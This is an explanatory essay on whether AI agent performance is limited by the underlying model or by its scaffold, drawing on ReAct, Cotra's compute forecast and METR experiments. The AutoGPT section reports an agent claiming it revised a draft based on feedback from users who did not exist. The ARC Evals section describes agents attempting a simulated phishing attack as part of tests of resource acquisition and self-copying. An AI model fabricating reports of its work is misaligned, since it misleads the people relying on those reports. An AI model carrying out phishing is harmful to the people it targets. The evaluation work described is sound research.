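# Evidence that AI agent performance is limited by the underlying model

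## Background: agents, scaffolds and forecasts based on training compute

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps by repeatedly calling a trained language model. The model takes in text and outputs more text. A scaffold (many engineers say "harness") is the software around the model that turns some of this output into actions, such as a web search or a command in a game, and feeds the results back in as new text. An agent's performance depends on both the model and the scaffold, and people disagree about which of them is limiting it.

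The disagreement matters for forecasting. Several well-known forecasts of when transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive are based on when a developer could afford to train one sufficiently capable model. These forecasts do not account for the scaffold.

### One task through the loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described a very simple scaffold of this kind in *ReAct*, short for "reason" and "act". They used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, or "weights", the numbers that training adjusts. They did not change the weights and worked only with the model's input and output text.

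One of their test beds was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where one type of task is to examine a paper under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert policy can take more than 50 steps. A run goes roughly like this. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from two worked examples of similar tasks, a description of the room, and the goal. The model then outputs a "thought", which is text that has no effect on the game. In this case, the thought is that it needs to find a paper and then a lamp, and that paper is probably on a table. The scaffold adds the thought to the prompt and calls the model again, which this time outputs an action, "go to coffeetable 1". The scaffold passes the action to the game and adds the game's description of what is on the table to the prompt. The model later outputs "take paper 2", then a thought that the first half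 is done and that lamps tend to stand on desks, then more moves around the room, and finally "use desklamp 1".

At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains all observations and actions so far, and draws its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. An ordinary game-playing agent chooses from the set $A$ of moves that the game accepts. ReAct enlarges this set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ returns no observation and only extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. The weights don't change between calls, so whatever the agent "remembers" about the paper and the lamp is in the context, which the scaffold maintains. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, still describes the cycle in these terms.

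The thoughts seemed to help a good deal. Yao and colleagues tried six prompts on 134 unseen games, and the best solved 71%. When they removed the thoughts from the same examples, the best prompt solved 45%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. It attributes the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test task, and reports that swapping in synonyms was enough to disrupt it. Under either explanation, changing the prompt, which is part of the scaffold, made a large difference with the same model.

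The same experiments also produced a failure that is hard to attribute to either the model or the scaffold. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the agent could search for an entity, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. Sometimes it got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues classified this as a "reasoning error", a category that made up 47% of the failures they labelled by hand, but they suspected the cause was the decoding rule, which always chose the most likely next word. A scaffold could detect the repetition and stop it, but a stronger model might also avoid it.

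### Pretraining, post-training, inference compute and scaffold

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) describes how one might automate customer service calls. Developers would first pretrain a model on a large body of internet text until it writes grammatical and superficially sensible English. They would then train it to predict what human representatives said in recorded calls, and later improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that people rate highly. Both of these steps are post-training, since they come after pretraining and change the weights. During live calls, software would feed the model transcripts, convert its text to speech, and let a human take over if necessary. This software is a scaffold, and the computation each live call uses is inference compute, as opposed to training compute.

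On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues varied three of these things separately.

- **Scaffold.** An agent with actions but no thoughts answered 25.7% of questions correctly, and adding thoughts raised this to 27.4%. (Reasoning with no Wikipedia access at all did slightly better, at 29.4%.)
- **Inference compute.** Sampling 21 chains of reasoning per question and taking the majority answer, instead of relying on a single chain, raised the reasoning-only score from 29.4% to 33.4%.
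- **Post-training.** On smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct prompting did worst of the four methods compared. After further training on 3,000 successful ReAct runs it did best, and the 8-billion model with this training beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one.

The categories overlap. A scaffold that samples 21 answers also uses more inference compute, and post-training on successful runs changes the weights to produce behavior that previously required a prompt.

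Researchers use "base model" in two senses. Yao and colleagues call PaLM-540B the base model of their experiments, meaning the model to which they applied the prompting methods. Elsewhere the phrase often means a model that has only been pretrained. PaLM-540B fits both senses, but the models in today's commercial agents have also had a great deal of post-training. Here, "base model" means the fully trained model inside an agent, as opposed to the scaffold, and "pretrained-only model" means a model that has had no post-training. The definition matters because "the base model limits the agent" would be a much stronger claim if it meant that post-training could not help either.

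### The 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), she defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25.

In her report, Cotra estimates only the year in which an AI project might be able to obtain the computation to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the report, defines this as one model that, if many copies of it were run, would change the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution. Cotra writes that "for a single model to have a transformative impact on its own", it would probably have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a human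 does. She pictures either a model that can take over a wide range of jobs or an "automated scientist/engineer" that speeds up research on other powerful technologies by much more than ten times.

The estimate has two halves, a requirement and a budget. For the requirement, Cotra counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and uses the formula

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

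$F$ is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a human would process in one second. Cotra's central estimate is $10^{16}$, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. $P$ is the number of parameters, about $3 \times 10^{14}$. The term $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points a model of that size needs, based on trends in existing systems. $H$, the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

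In a worked example about learning video games, Cotra uses $K = 1700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. With her central $F$ and $P$, these values give about $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP for a one-second horizon and about $2 \times 10^{38}$ for a one-year horizon. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and her own medians range from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP depending on it. The low end of that range is about four million times the $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train PaLM.

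The formula with a brain-sized network is one of several families of "anchors". The table gives their medians and the weights Cotra placed on them. The neural-network range is from her report, and the other figures are from Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | What stands in for training a transformative model | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
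| Neural network (three horizon lengths) | Training a network that runs at about the brain's rate | $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ | 65% |
| Genome | The same rate, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

To estimate the budget, Cotra extrapolates three trends. Better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and after 2025 the money a developer will spend on one training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra then calculates the chance that a transformative model is affordable in a given year as the chance that the year's budget covers the required computation. The median year is 2052, which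 Cotra rounded to 2050, and the chance is about 8% before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

Some of these inputs have proved inaccurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox found in 2025 that Cotra had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. That error changes the forecast dates, but it doesn't affect whether the cost of training one model is the right thing to track. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also estimates the compute to train "a transformative model", but it uses scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to its size and training data, instead of the brain. Such forecasts are compute-anchored, meaning that they estimate the training compute a transformative system needs and date its arrival by when that compute becomes affordable.

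### Why scaffolds bear on the choice of unit

Cotra told Filan that the single model was a proxy, concrete enough to yield a median, and that transformative AI might take another form. The proxy could give too late a date, she said, because hand-written programming combined with several specialised models might bring about the transformation before anyone could train one model to do it alone. Such a combination would be similar to a scaffold. Epoch AI likewise treats the report's question as a "soft upper bound" on the date, since training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route.

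At the report's own rates, and before any of the trends reaches its ceiling, the budget grows tenfold relative to the requirement about every two and a half years. If software around a weaker model could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute (researchers call such a factor a compute-equivalent gain), the transformative system would arrive nearly eight years before the forecast date, and the formula has no term to account for this. The system might also be expensive to run, because a scaffold that calls its model thousands of times uses inference compute, while the forecast tracks only the cost of training. But if scaffolds can only bring out what a base model is already close to doing, the cost of training remains the right quantity to forecast.

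The report does describe something like a scaffold, but as a training technique. Cotra suggests that researchers might train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, compose many of those steps into a long chain or a tree search, and then train the model to imitate the final result directly. This could shorten the effective horizon and so reduce the compute needed to train the model, but the model itself would still have to be good enough.

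### The argument in numbered form

Cotra's report came out two years before ReAct, so it could not appeal to any record of how language-model agents succeed and fail. That record now exists, and one can build from it an argument for the choice she made on other grounds:

1. The autonomous agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, failed for want of capability in the model, and better scaffolds would not have saved them.
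2. Gains from scaffolds level off: with the base model held fixed, further work on the scaffold adds less and less.
3. The scores of agents differ mainly with the base model, and they rise over time mainly because new base models replace old ones.
4. Better base models require more training compute.
5. Therefore the single trained model is the right unit for a forecast of transformative AI.

Only the claim about training compute connects agents to the forecast. Without it, the claims above it could all be true and still give a reason only to watch the models, perhaps by counting releases or tracking scores, and not to watch training compute. The conclusion is also stronger than it seems, because it is about a *single* model and systems that nobody has built yet, whereas the evidence comes from agents that people have already run.

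## What it means for the model to be the bottleneck

People who say that the model limits an agent can mean several different things, and they sometimes quote evidence for one as if it supported another. To keep the meanings apart, it helps to write an agent's performance as a function

$$B(m, h, c)$$

where $m$ is the base model, $h$ is the scaffold, $c$ is the inference budget for each task, and $B$ is the fraction of a fixed set of tasks that the agent completes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use a similar function with no term for the budget. It deserves one, because some scaffolds, like the 21-answer vote on HotpotQA, work mainly by spending more.

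### Three claims and their tests

The *variation claim* is that when several models are each run under several scaffolds, scores differ more between models than between scaffolds.

The *marginal claim* is that, for a single agent as it stands today, effort put into its model would raise $B$ more than the same effort put into its scaffold. This claim is the closest to the ordinary meaning of a bottleneck, the factor whose improvement raises performance most while improvements in the others add little.

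The *no-substitute claim* is about what a weak model $m_0$ could ever do. For some target score $B^*$,

$$\max_h B(m_0, h, c) < B^*$$

so no scaffold gets the model to the target within the budget. In the terms of Dul (2015), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, a good enough model is then a necessary condition: without it failure is guaranteed, and no other factor can compensate.

All three kinds of claim appear in the numbered argument. The no-substitute claim is that better scaffolds would not have saved AutoGPT, given the models of 2023. The marginal claim is that scaffold gains level off, and the variation claim is that scores differ mainly with the base model. The forecast depends most on the no-substitute claim, because a scaffold that made a much cheaper model transformative would bring the date forward, no matter how much of today's variation in scores the models explain.

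Testing the variation claim requires running each model with each scaffold, then comparing how much results vary across models with how much they vary across scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum at two models and two scaffolds. Everything else must stay the same. For example, when Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) swapped scaffolds on medical tasks in *MedicalHarness*, they kept the model's weights, the software serving it, the context window and a one-hour deadline fixed.

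To test the marginal claim, one starts with a single agent and separately tries a better model under the same scaffold and a better scaffold around the same model. These two changes have no common unit. Training a new model costs a developer far more than rewriting a prompt, so a fair comparison divides each gain by its cost. A customer who can switch to a new model by changing one line of code faces different costs, so the claim could be true for the customer but false for the developer.

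The no-substitute claim calls for running the best current scaffold on an old model. If the old model reaches the target, the claim is false. If it falls short, a better scaffold might still exist. *ReCreate* gives a sense of how much room there can be: *ReCreate* (2026) reports one fixed model under five scaffolds, of which the best solved 147 software issues, while 184 were solvable under at least one of the five. Anyone who had tried only the best scaffold would have blamed the model for the other 37. (Five scaffolds are also five attempts, so luck probably accounts for some of the 37.)

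The claim that scaffolding cannot substitute for a better model also needs a limit on what counts as a scaffold. If a programmer wrote the solution to a task into the scaffold, or had it call a stronger model, almost any base model could then succeed. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes general scaffolding, such as a file system and generic context management, from controllers that developers build for one family of environments. The claim is only interesting for general scaffolding.

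### Reading a two-by-two table

Here are some invented scores for two models and two scaffolds.

| | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Newer model | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Average | 30% | 50% | 40% |

The model's main effect is 30 points, the difference between the row averages, and the scaffold's is 20 points, the difference between the column averages. The better scaffold adds 10 points to the older model and 30 to the newer one, and this dependence of the scaffold's effect on the model is the interaction.

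To turn such a table into shares of variance, Wang and colleagues write each score as

$$y = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$ are the deviations due to model and scaffold, $\gamma_{mh}$ is the interaction, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between repeated runs. For the newer model in the better scaffold, with no noise, this gives 70 = 40 + 15 + 10 + 5. The squares of the three deviations are 225, 100 and 25 in every cell, so the model accounts for 64% of the variance, the scaffold for 29% and the interaction for 7%. Wang and colleagues count the interaction towards the scaffold, which would make its share 36%. One could just as well count it towards the model, for 71%.

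On these numbers, the variation claim is true. The no-substitute claim also holds, at least for these two scaffolds and a target of 40%, because the older model reaches only 30% with the better scaffold. Whether the marginal claim holds depends on the starting point. From the older model in the plain scaffold, switching to the newer model adds 20 points, while switching to the better scaffold adds 10. With the newer model, the better scaffold adds 30 points, but the table includes no better model to compare that gain with.

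Interactions like this occur in practice, but small samples make them hard to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adding worked examples to the prompt tripled the score gap between two Claude models on τ-bench, where agents serve a simulated retail customer. But each condition had only 15 tasks, and an identical rerun of one condition moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

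### Fifty steps

If a task has 50 steps and any uncorrected error makes the task fail, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes it with probability $p^{50}$. That is about 8% at $p = 0.95$ and 61% at $p = 0.99$. If the scaffold catches and corrects half of the errors, the error rates per step fall from 5% to 2.5% and from 1% to 0.5%, and the completion rates rise to about 28% and 78%.

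| Reliability per step | No checking | Half of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% |

The better model adds 50 points or more under either scaffold, and the checking adds about 20 points to the weaker model and 17 to the stronger one. In ratios the checking looks far more useful to the weaker model, whose success rate it multiplies by 3.7, against 1.3 for the stronger. A third scale removes the difference altogether. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps that a model can complete with success rate $s$:

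$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a 50% success rate, the weaker model completes about 14 steps without checking and 27 with it, while the stronger model completes about 69 without checking and 138 with it. Checking roughly doubles the length for both models, so whether model and scaffold "interact" depends on whether one measures points, ratios or lengths.

The calculation also complicates the no-substitute claim. If the model errs with probability $e$ at each step and the scaffold corrects a fraction $d$ of the errors, the remaining error rate is $e(1-d)$. A scaffold that corrected four errors in five would raise the 95% model's per-step accuracy to 99%. The model and the scaffold are perfect substitutes here, but only because the calculation assumes that $d$ does not depend on the model. When the scaffold checks steps by asking the same model whether they look right, a weak model will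 probably miss many of its own errors, which lowers $d$.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, worked out how far imperfect checking can go. They considered a scaffold that samples programs from a model until one passes a set of unit tests, which are short automatic checks of what a program does. Say each attempt is correct with probability $a$, and wrong but able to pass with probability $f$. If correct programs always pass, then with unlimited attempts the final accuracy is

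$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a}{a + f}$$

If $a$ were 40% and $f$ were 10%, the weak model would reach at most 80%, so it could never match a model that is right 85% of the time on its first try. Stroebl and colleagues tested real models on two coding benchmarks, using more extensive hidden tests to check which passing programs were correct. Weaker models more often produced incorrect programs that passed the original tests, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples.

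A perfect check makes $f$ zero, which removes the ceiling for any task that the model sometimes solves. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) calculates that a perfect selector, choosing among all the runs on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2 (a benchmark of command-line tasks), would solve 98.9% of the tasks. Those runs come from many different models, so the figure doesn't show that a weak model could reach it alone. But it does suggest that some scores are low because nobody can reliably tell good runs from bad ones. So the no-substitute claim is much weaker for work with exact checks that are easy to run, such as formal proofs, than for work where the only available judge is another language model.

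### Where the assumptions fail

The figures of 8% and 61% depend on errors being independent and equally likely at every step. If the agent were 99% reliable per step on half of the tasks and 91% reliable on the other half, its average would still be 95%, but it would complete about 31% of tasks instead of 8%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

This kind of mixture has already made real data harder to interpret. METR, a research organisation, measures how often agents complete tasks that take humans different lengths of time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results fit a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes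 On* (February 2026), because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton showed success rates falling more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then proved that curves of this shape can't show how the hazard changes during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve, and so can tasks whose hazard rises. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In an earlier METR release, they were evidence against a constant or falling hazard for five frontier models, though under assumptions that the data can't verify. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

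There is better evidence that one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned integers to words and asked them to keep a running sum as new words came in, so the task needed neither planning nor outside knowledge. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Consistent with this, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The later steps in those runs may simply have been harder, though, an explanation that Sinha and colleagues ruled out for their own task by planting the errors.

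Sinha and colleagues found two ways to reduce the effect of a model's earlier errors on its later answers. The first was to train the model with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The accuracy of models trained this way stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The second, for models without this training, was to delete the earlier turns from the prompt, which a scaffold can do. Majority voting over several samples helped only marginally and did not reproduce the gains from a larger model.

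The remaining assumption is that the scaffold fixes every error it catches. If repairs succeed only 60% of the time, catching half the errors removes 30% of them, and the weaker model completes about 17% of tasks instead of 28%. Repairs seem to be a weak point. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents used it in only about one in eight of these cases. An agent or a tool raised an alarm in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. The sample includes only failed runs, so it excludes any that an agent rescued, and the true repair rate must be above zero. The ignored evidence also doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold was at fault, since a stronger model might have noticed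 it, or a scaffold might have forced a check.

### Variance shares depend on the sample

Another weakness of the variation claim is that its truth depends on which models and scaffolds someone compares. In the hypothetical example below, three scaffolds have effects of −8, 0 and +8 points, and there is no interaction or noise. The rows differ only in the choice of models.

| Average scores of the three models | Variance due to models | Variance due to scaffolds | Models' share |
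|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, 60%, 62% (near-identical) | 2.7 | 42.7 | 6% |
| 20%, 45%, 70% (years apart) | 416.7 | 42.7 | 91% |

Replacing the worst scaffold with the best gains 16 points in both rows, yet scaffolds explain 94% of the variance in one row and 9% in the other. Adding a badly broken scaffold to the comparison would increase the share explained by scaffolds.

Geneticists have the same trouble with heritability, since an estimate applies only to a population with a particular mix of genes and environments. Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation*, distinguished the analysis of variance from the analysis of causes. The choice of sample may also explain some of the disagreement among published studies of agents. Zhang and colleagues picked three models close together on a coding leaderboard and found that scaffolds accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models did, while *Harbor Adapters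 and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a range of model effects 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects.

A forecast that spans decades should presumably compare both models and scaffolds from different years. Testing old and new models only in this year's scaffolds would not measure how much scaffolds have improved over the same period.

### A bottleneck is not a sufficient condition

Even if the model is the bottleneck, a better model may not be enough. Suppose an agent's score is the lower of what its model and its scaffold can support:

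$$B = \min(m, h)$$

If the model supports a score of up to 40% and the scaffold supports up to 60%, the agent scores 40%, and improving the scaffold doesn't raise the score. A new model that supports 90% raises the score to 60%, and the scaffold becomes the bottleneck. The inference budget likewise becomes the bottleneck if the new model costs too much to run for as long as the task requires.

A compute-anchored forecast can therefore be too early as well as too late. Even if no scaffold can make up for a weaker model, a developer could train the required model by the forecast date and still have to wait for the scaffold or cheaper inference.

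## Why the autonomous agents of 2023 disappointed

The programs BabyAGI and AutoGPT became famous in spring 2023 and soon disappointed most of the people who tried them. Both were scaffolds with no model of their own, and usually ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The argument's first premise is that they failed because of those models. Testing it means working out how much of the failure would have remained with better software around the same models.

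### How the two programs worked

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and thought GPT-4 might be able to run a whole company by itself. The program he published had only 105 lines of code. The user types in an objective and a first task, and the program then runs an infinite loop, which Nakajima's README for *babyagi* (2023) describes roughly as follows:

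1. The program takes the first task off the list.
2. It sends the model a prompt with the objective and that task, and treats the reply as the result.
3. It stores the result in Pinecone, a database from which it can later retrieve related text.
4. It sends a second prompt, with the objective, the latest result and the current list, and adds whatever new tasks the model returns.
5. It sends a third prompt to have the model reorder the list, and starts again.

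Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a seven-day meal plan in Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). The model might list tasks such as researching healthy meals, planning the week, and writing the dinner recipes to a file. But Nakajima's original version could not have written the file because, as Kahn notes, it didn't carry out its own responses. Other developers soon added that ability, including LangChain, which makes a software library for linking prompts together. LangChain's *BabyAGI* documentation warns that without tools the program produces a list of tasks but no concrete results.

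AutoGPT could take actions from its first release, which Toran Bruce Richards of the small software company Significant Gravitas uploaded on March 30, 2023. The user gives the agent a name, a role and goals. At each step, the program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the current time and any stored memories that seem relevant. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces a version in which the memories follow the words "This reminds you of these events from your past". The model must reply in a fixed format with a thought, its reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and one command, such as a web search. The program carries out the command, and the thoughts become input for later steps.

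AutoGPT used ReAct's alternation of thought and action, and added a memory and self-criticism. The lack of worked examples probably hurt its performance. ReAct's prompts contained examples of similar tasks, but AutoGPT was supposed to pursue any goal a user typed in, so nobody could prepare matching examples.

By default, AutoGPT waited for the user to approve each command. A "continuous mode" removed this check, but the developers recommended against it in the *Auto-GPT* README, partly because the agent might run forever.

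### Spring 2023

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reports that AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars in about seven days on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers use stars to bookmark projects they like. People posted videos of BabyAGI looking for sales leads, and some used versions of AutoGPT to write, test and debug software. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that agents based on GPT were "potentially much more powerful" than language models alone. Kahn thought these free programs could threaten well-funded start-ups such as Adept AI, which had raised $415 million to build commercial assistants.

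AutoGPT's developers promised much less. They called it an experiment that might not do well in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

A reviewer at Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with both programs and found no practical use for either. In the best AutoGPT session, the agent tried to build a three-page website for a fictional web design company. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced three pages of mediocre design and invented copy. The reviewer had specified that the company did not collect or sell user data, but the privacy policy listed the kinds of data it would collect. In another session, AutoGPT planned to test a draft tutorial on a group of users. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had revised the draft based on their feedback, although there were no users.

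When the reviewer asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 tutorials, it listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial. It then rewrote the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It kept going until the reviewer stopped it.

Failures like these were also expensive because every step required another paid call to the model. Analytics India Magazine lists GPT-4's prices at the time as $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. At those prices, a 50-step run with a 6,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply at each step would cost $10.50, even if it accomplished nothing. The magazine quotes a disappointed user who had "wasted $10 of API access".

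The model clearly caused some of this. The goals included the instruction about user data, but the model produced text that contradicted it. It also made up the feedback. The reviewer took this view, noting that AutoGPT only chained together answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and expected the agents to improve as the models did.

The reviewer's biggest complaint was that neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI asked follow-up questions, but AutoGPT's prompt explicitly included the constraint "No user assistance". BabyAGI's failure to stop was also a design choice, because it ran in an infinite loop that would continue however good the model was. LangChain's version stops when the task list is empty or after a set number of loops. BabyAGI may have returned to old topics for a similar reason, since the prompt that generated new tasks included the latest result but not earlier ones. A better model might have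 avoided this by keeping finished work on the task list, but the scaffold made that harder than necessary.

BabyAGI also used GPT-3.5 by default, so some early users were probably judging it with the weaker of the two models.

### The ARC Evals report

A few sessions by one reviewer are weak evidence, and none of them varied the model and the scaffold separately. In December 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) reported a more systematic test in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team tested how close agents were to being able to acquire resources, copy themselves to new computers and adapt to obstacles. They built four agents meant to perform about as well as the publicly available ones.

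The simplest agent could run commands on a computer and write down its reasoning. The other three could also browse the web and delegate subtasks to fresh copies of themselves. Two of the agents used the March 2023 release of GPT-4, one used a pre-release version, and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each agent attempted 12 tasks. Human overseers stepped in when a model refused a task on ethical grounds, so the results reflect ability more than willingness.

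The agents completed nine of the 48 attempts. All four found a password in a file system, and the best agent also made a phone call through an online service, listed the ten most-read BBC articles and looked up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in an image. These tasks were meant to be hard, and Kinniment and colleagues considered them significantly more complex than those in WebArena, a 2023 benchmark of simple tasks on websites.

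The longest example in the report is a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The agent took more than a hundred actions. It delegated the background research without mentioning that the student was at Harvard, so the research covered someone else with the same name. It then made an unconvincing fake login page from its own summary of the real one. Finally, it got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web host's sign-up page.

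It is hard to say whether the model or the scaffold caused the first of these errors. The scaffold started each copy with an empty context, so the copy had only the information in the message that the model wrote to it. Kinniment and colleagues often saw these messages leave out essentials such as account credentials. A more capable model might have included them, but a scaffold could also have passed them on automatically.

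Repetition was another common failure. For one of the agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a loop. Kinniment and colleagues thought the loops might be sensitive to small changes in the scaffold, in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or in the randomness of the model's output, so the loops may not reflect a lack of capability. The researchers also doubted that loops would become predictably less common as models grew. They had set the randomness to zero, which amounts to the decoding rule that Yao and colleagues suspected of causing ReAct's repetitions.

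Post-training may also have mattered. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version under almost the same scaffold, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless, not to do tasks like these. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few tasks and the pre-release model had a shorter context.

Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the quality of prompting and scaffolding seemed to affect their agents significantly, and that scaffolds might improve rapidly because few people had yet worked on them.

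### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR then measured how much its own scaffolds had improved over about a year and compared this with the effect of OpenAI's post-training. The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families, which METR describes as moderately easy. They included programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, rough numerical estimates, and 49 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents.

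The experiment used four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the last:

- **Basic.** A short prompt explains the situation, and the agent can run Bash commands and Python code.
- **Chat.** The agent uses OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls instead of plain text.
- **All tools.** The agent also has tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, and METR had adjusted the prompts and made the software more robust.
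- **All tools with a reward model.** At each step, the model proposes eight actions, and the scaffold picks the one that a second model rates highest. METR had trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

METR ran the basic scaffold with three versions of GPT-4: the pretrained-only model, the March 2023 release and the June 2023 update. It then kept the June version and changed the scaffold. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, a later model that had probably been through different pretraining, so that differences between the versions would reflect post-training alone. Each agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. Scores had levelled off by that point, so the budget probably did not limit their performance.

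| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 | All tools with a reward model | 38% ± 6 |

Post-training added about 26 points by METR's figures (the table's percentages are rounded), about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold. METR's year of scaffolding work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Treating the last two rows as independent samples gives a 95% interval for that gain from just below zero to about 16 points. A paired comparison might narrow this range, since the agents attempted the same tasks, but the result is compatible with the scaffolding having achieved almost nothing or having raised the score by half.

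METR also tested two scaffolds written by others: the August 2023 release of AutoGPT, which it modified to run on its own systems, and a LangChain version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. The ReAct agent performed very poorly until METR gave it the basic agent's code for running commands, which shortened long outputs and stopped Bash commands that ran too long. METR concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

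AutoGPT's failures were partly due to its scaffold, since a short prompt and two tools already worked better. But the best scaffold METR could build would still have left 62% of these moderately easy tasks unsolved. The model was therefore also a cause, unless there was a much better scaffold for it that METR did not find.

### Limits of the experiment

METR gives several reasons why its estimates could be too high. It chose tasks it expected to distinguish between agents of about this strength, and it included some families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on some of their tasks. A set with a wider spread of difficulty would probably show smaller differences between all the agents, including between the scaffolds.

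The 5% score for the pretrained-only model is the least reliable figure. METR spent only a day or two on its prompt, and thinks more effort would probably have raised the score and narrowed the gap. A pretrained-only model continues text, and does not reliably follow instructions or keep to the format a scaffold needs to recognise an action. Some of the 26 points may therefore come from making the model better at using abilities it already had from pretraining. Those points still count as an improvement in the underlying model, but they required no new pretraining, which matters for a forecast based on training compute.

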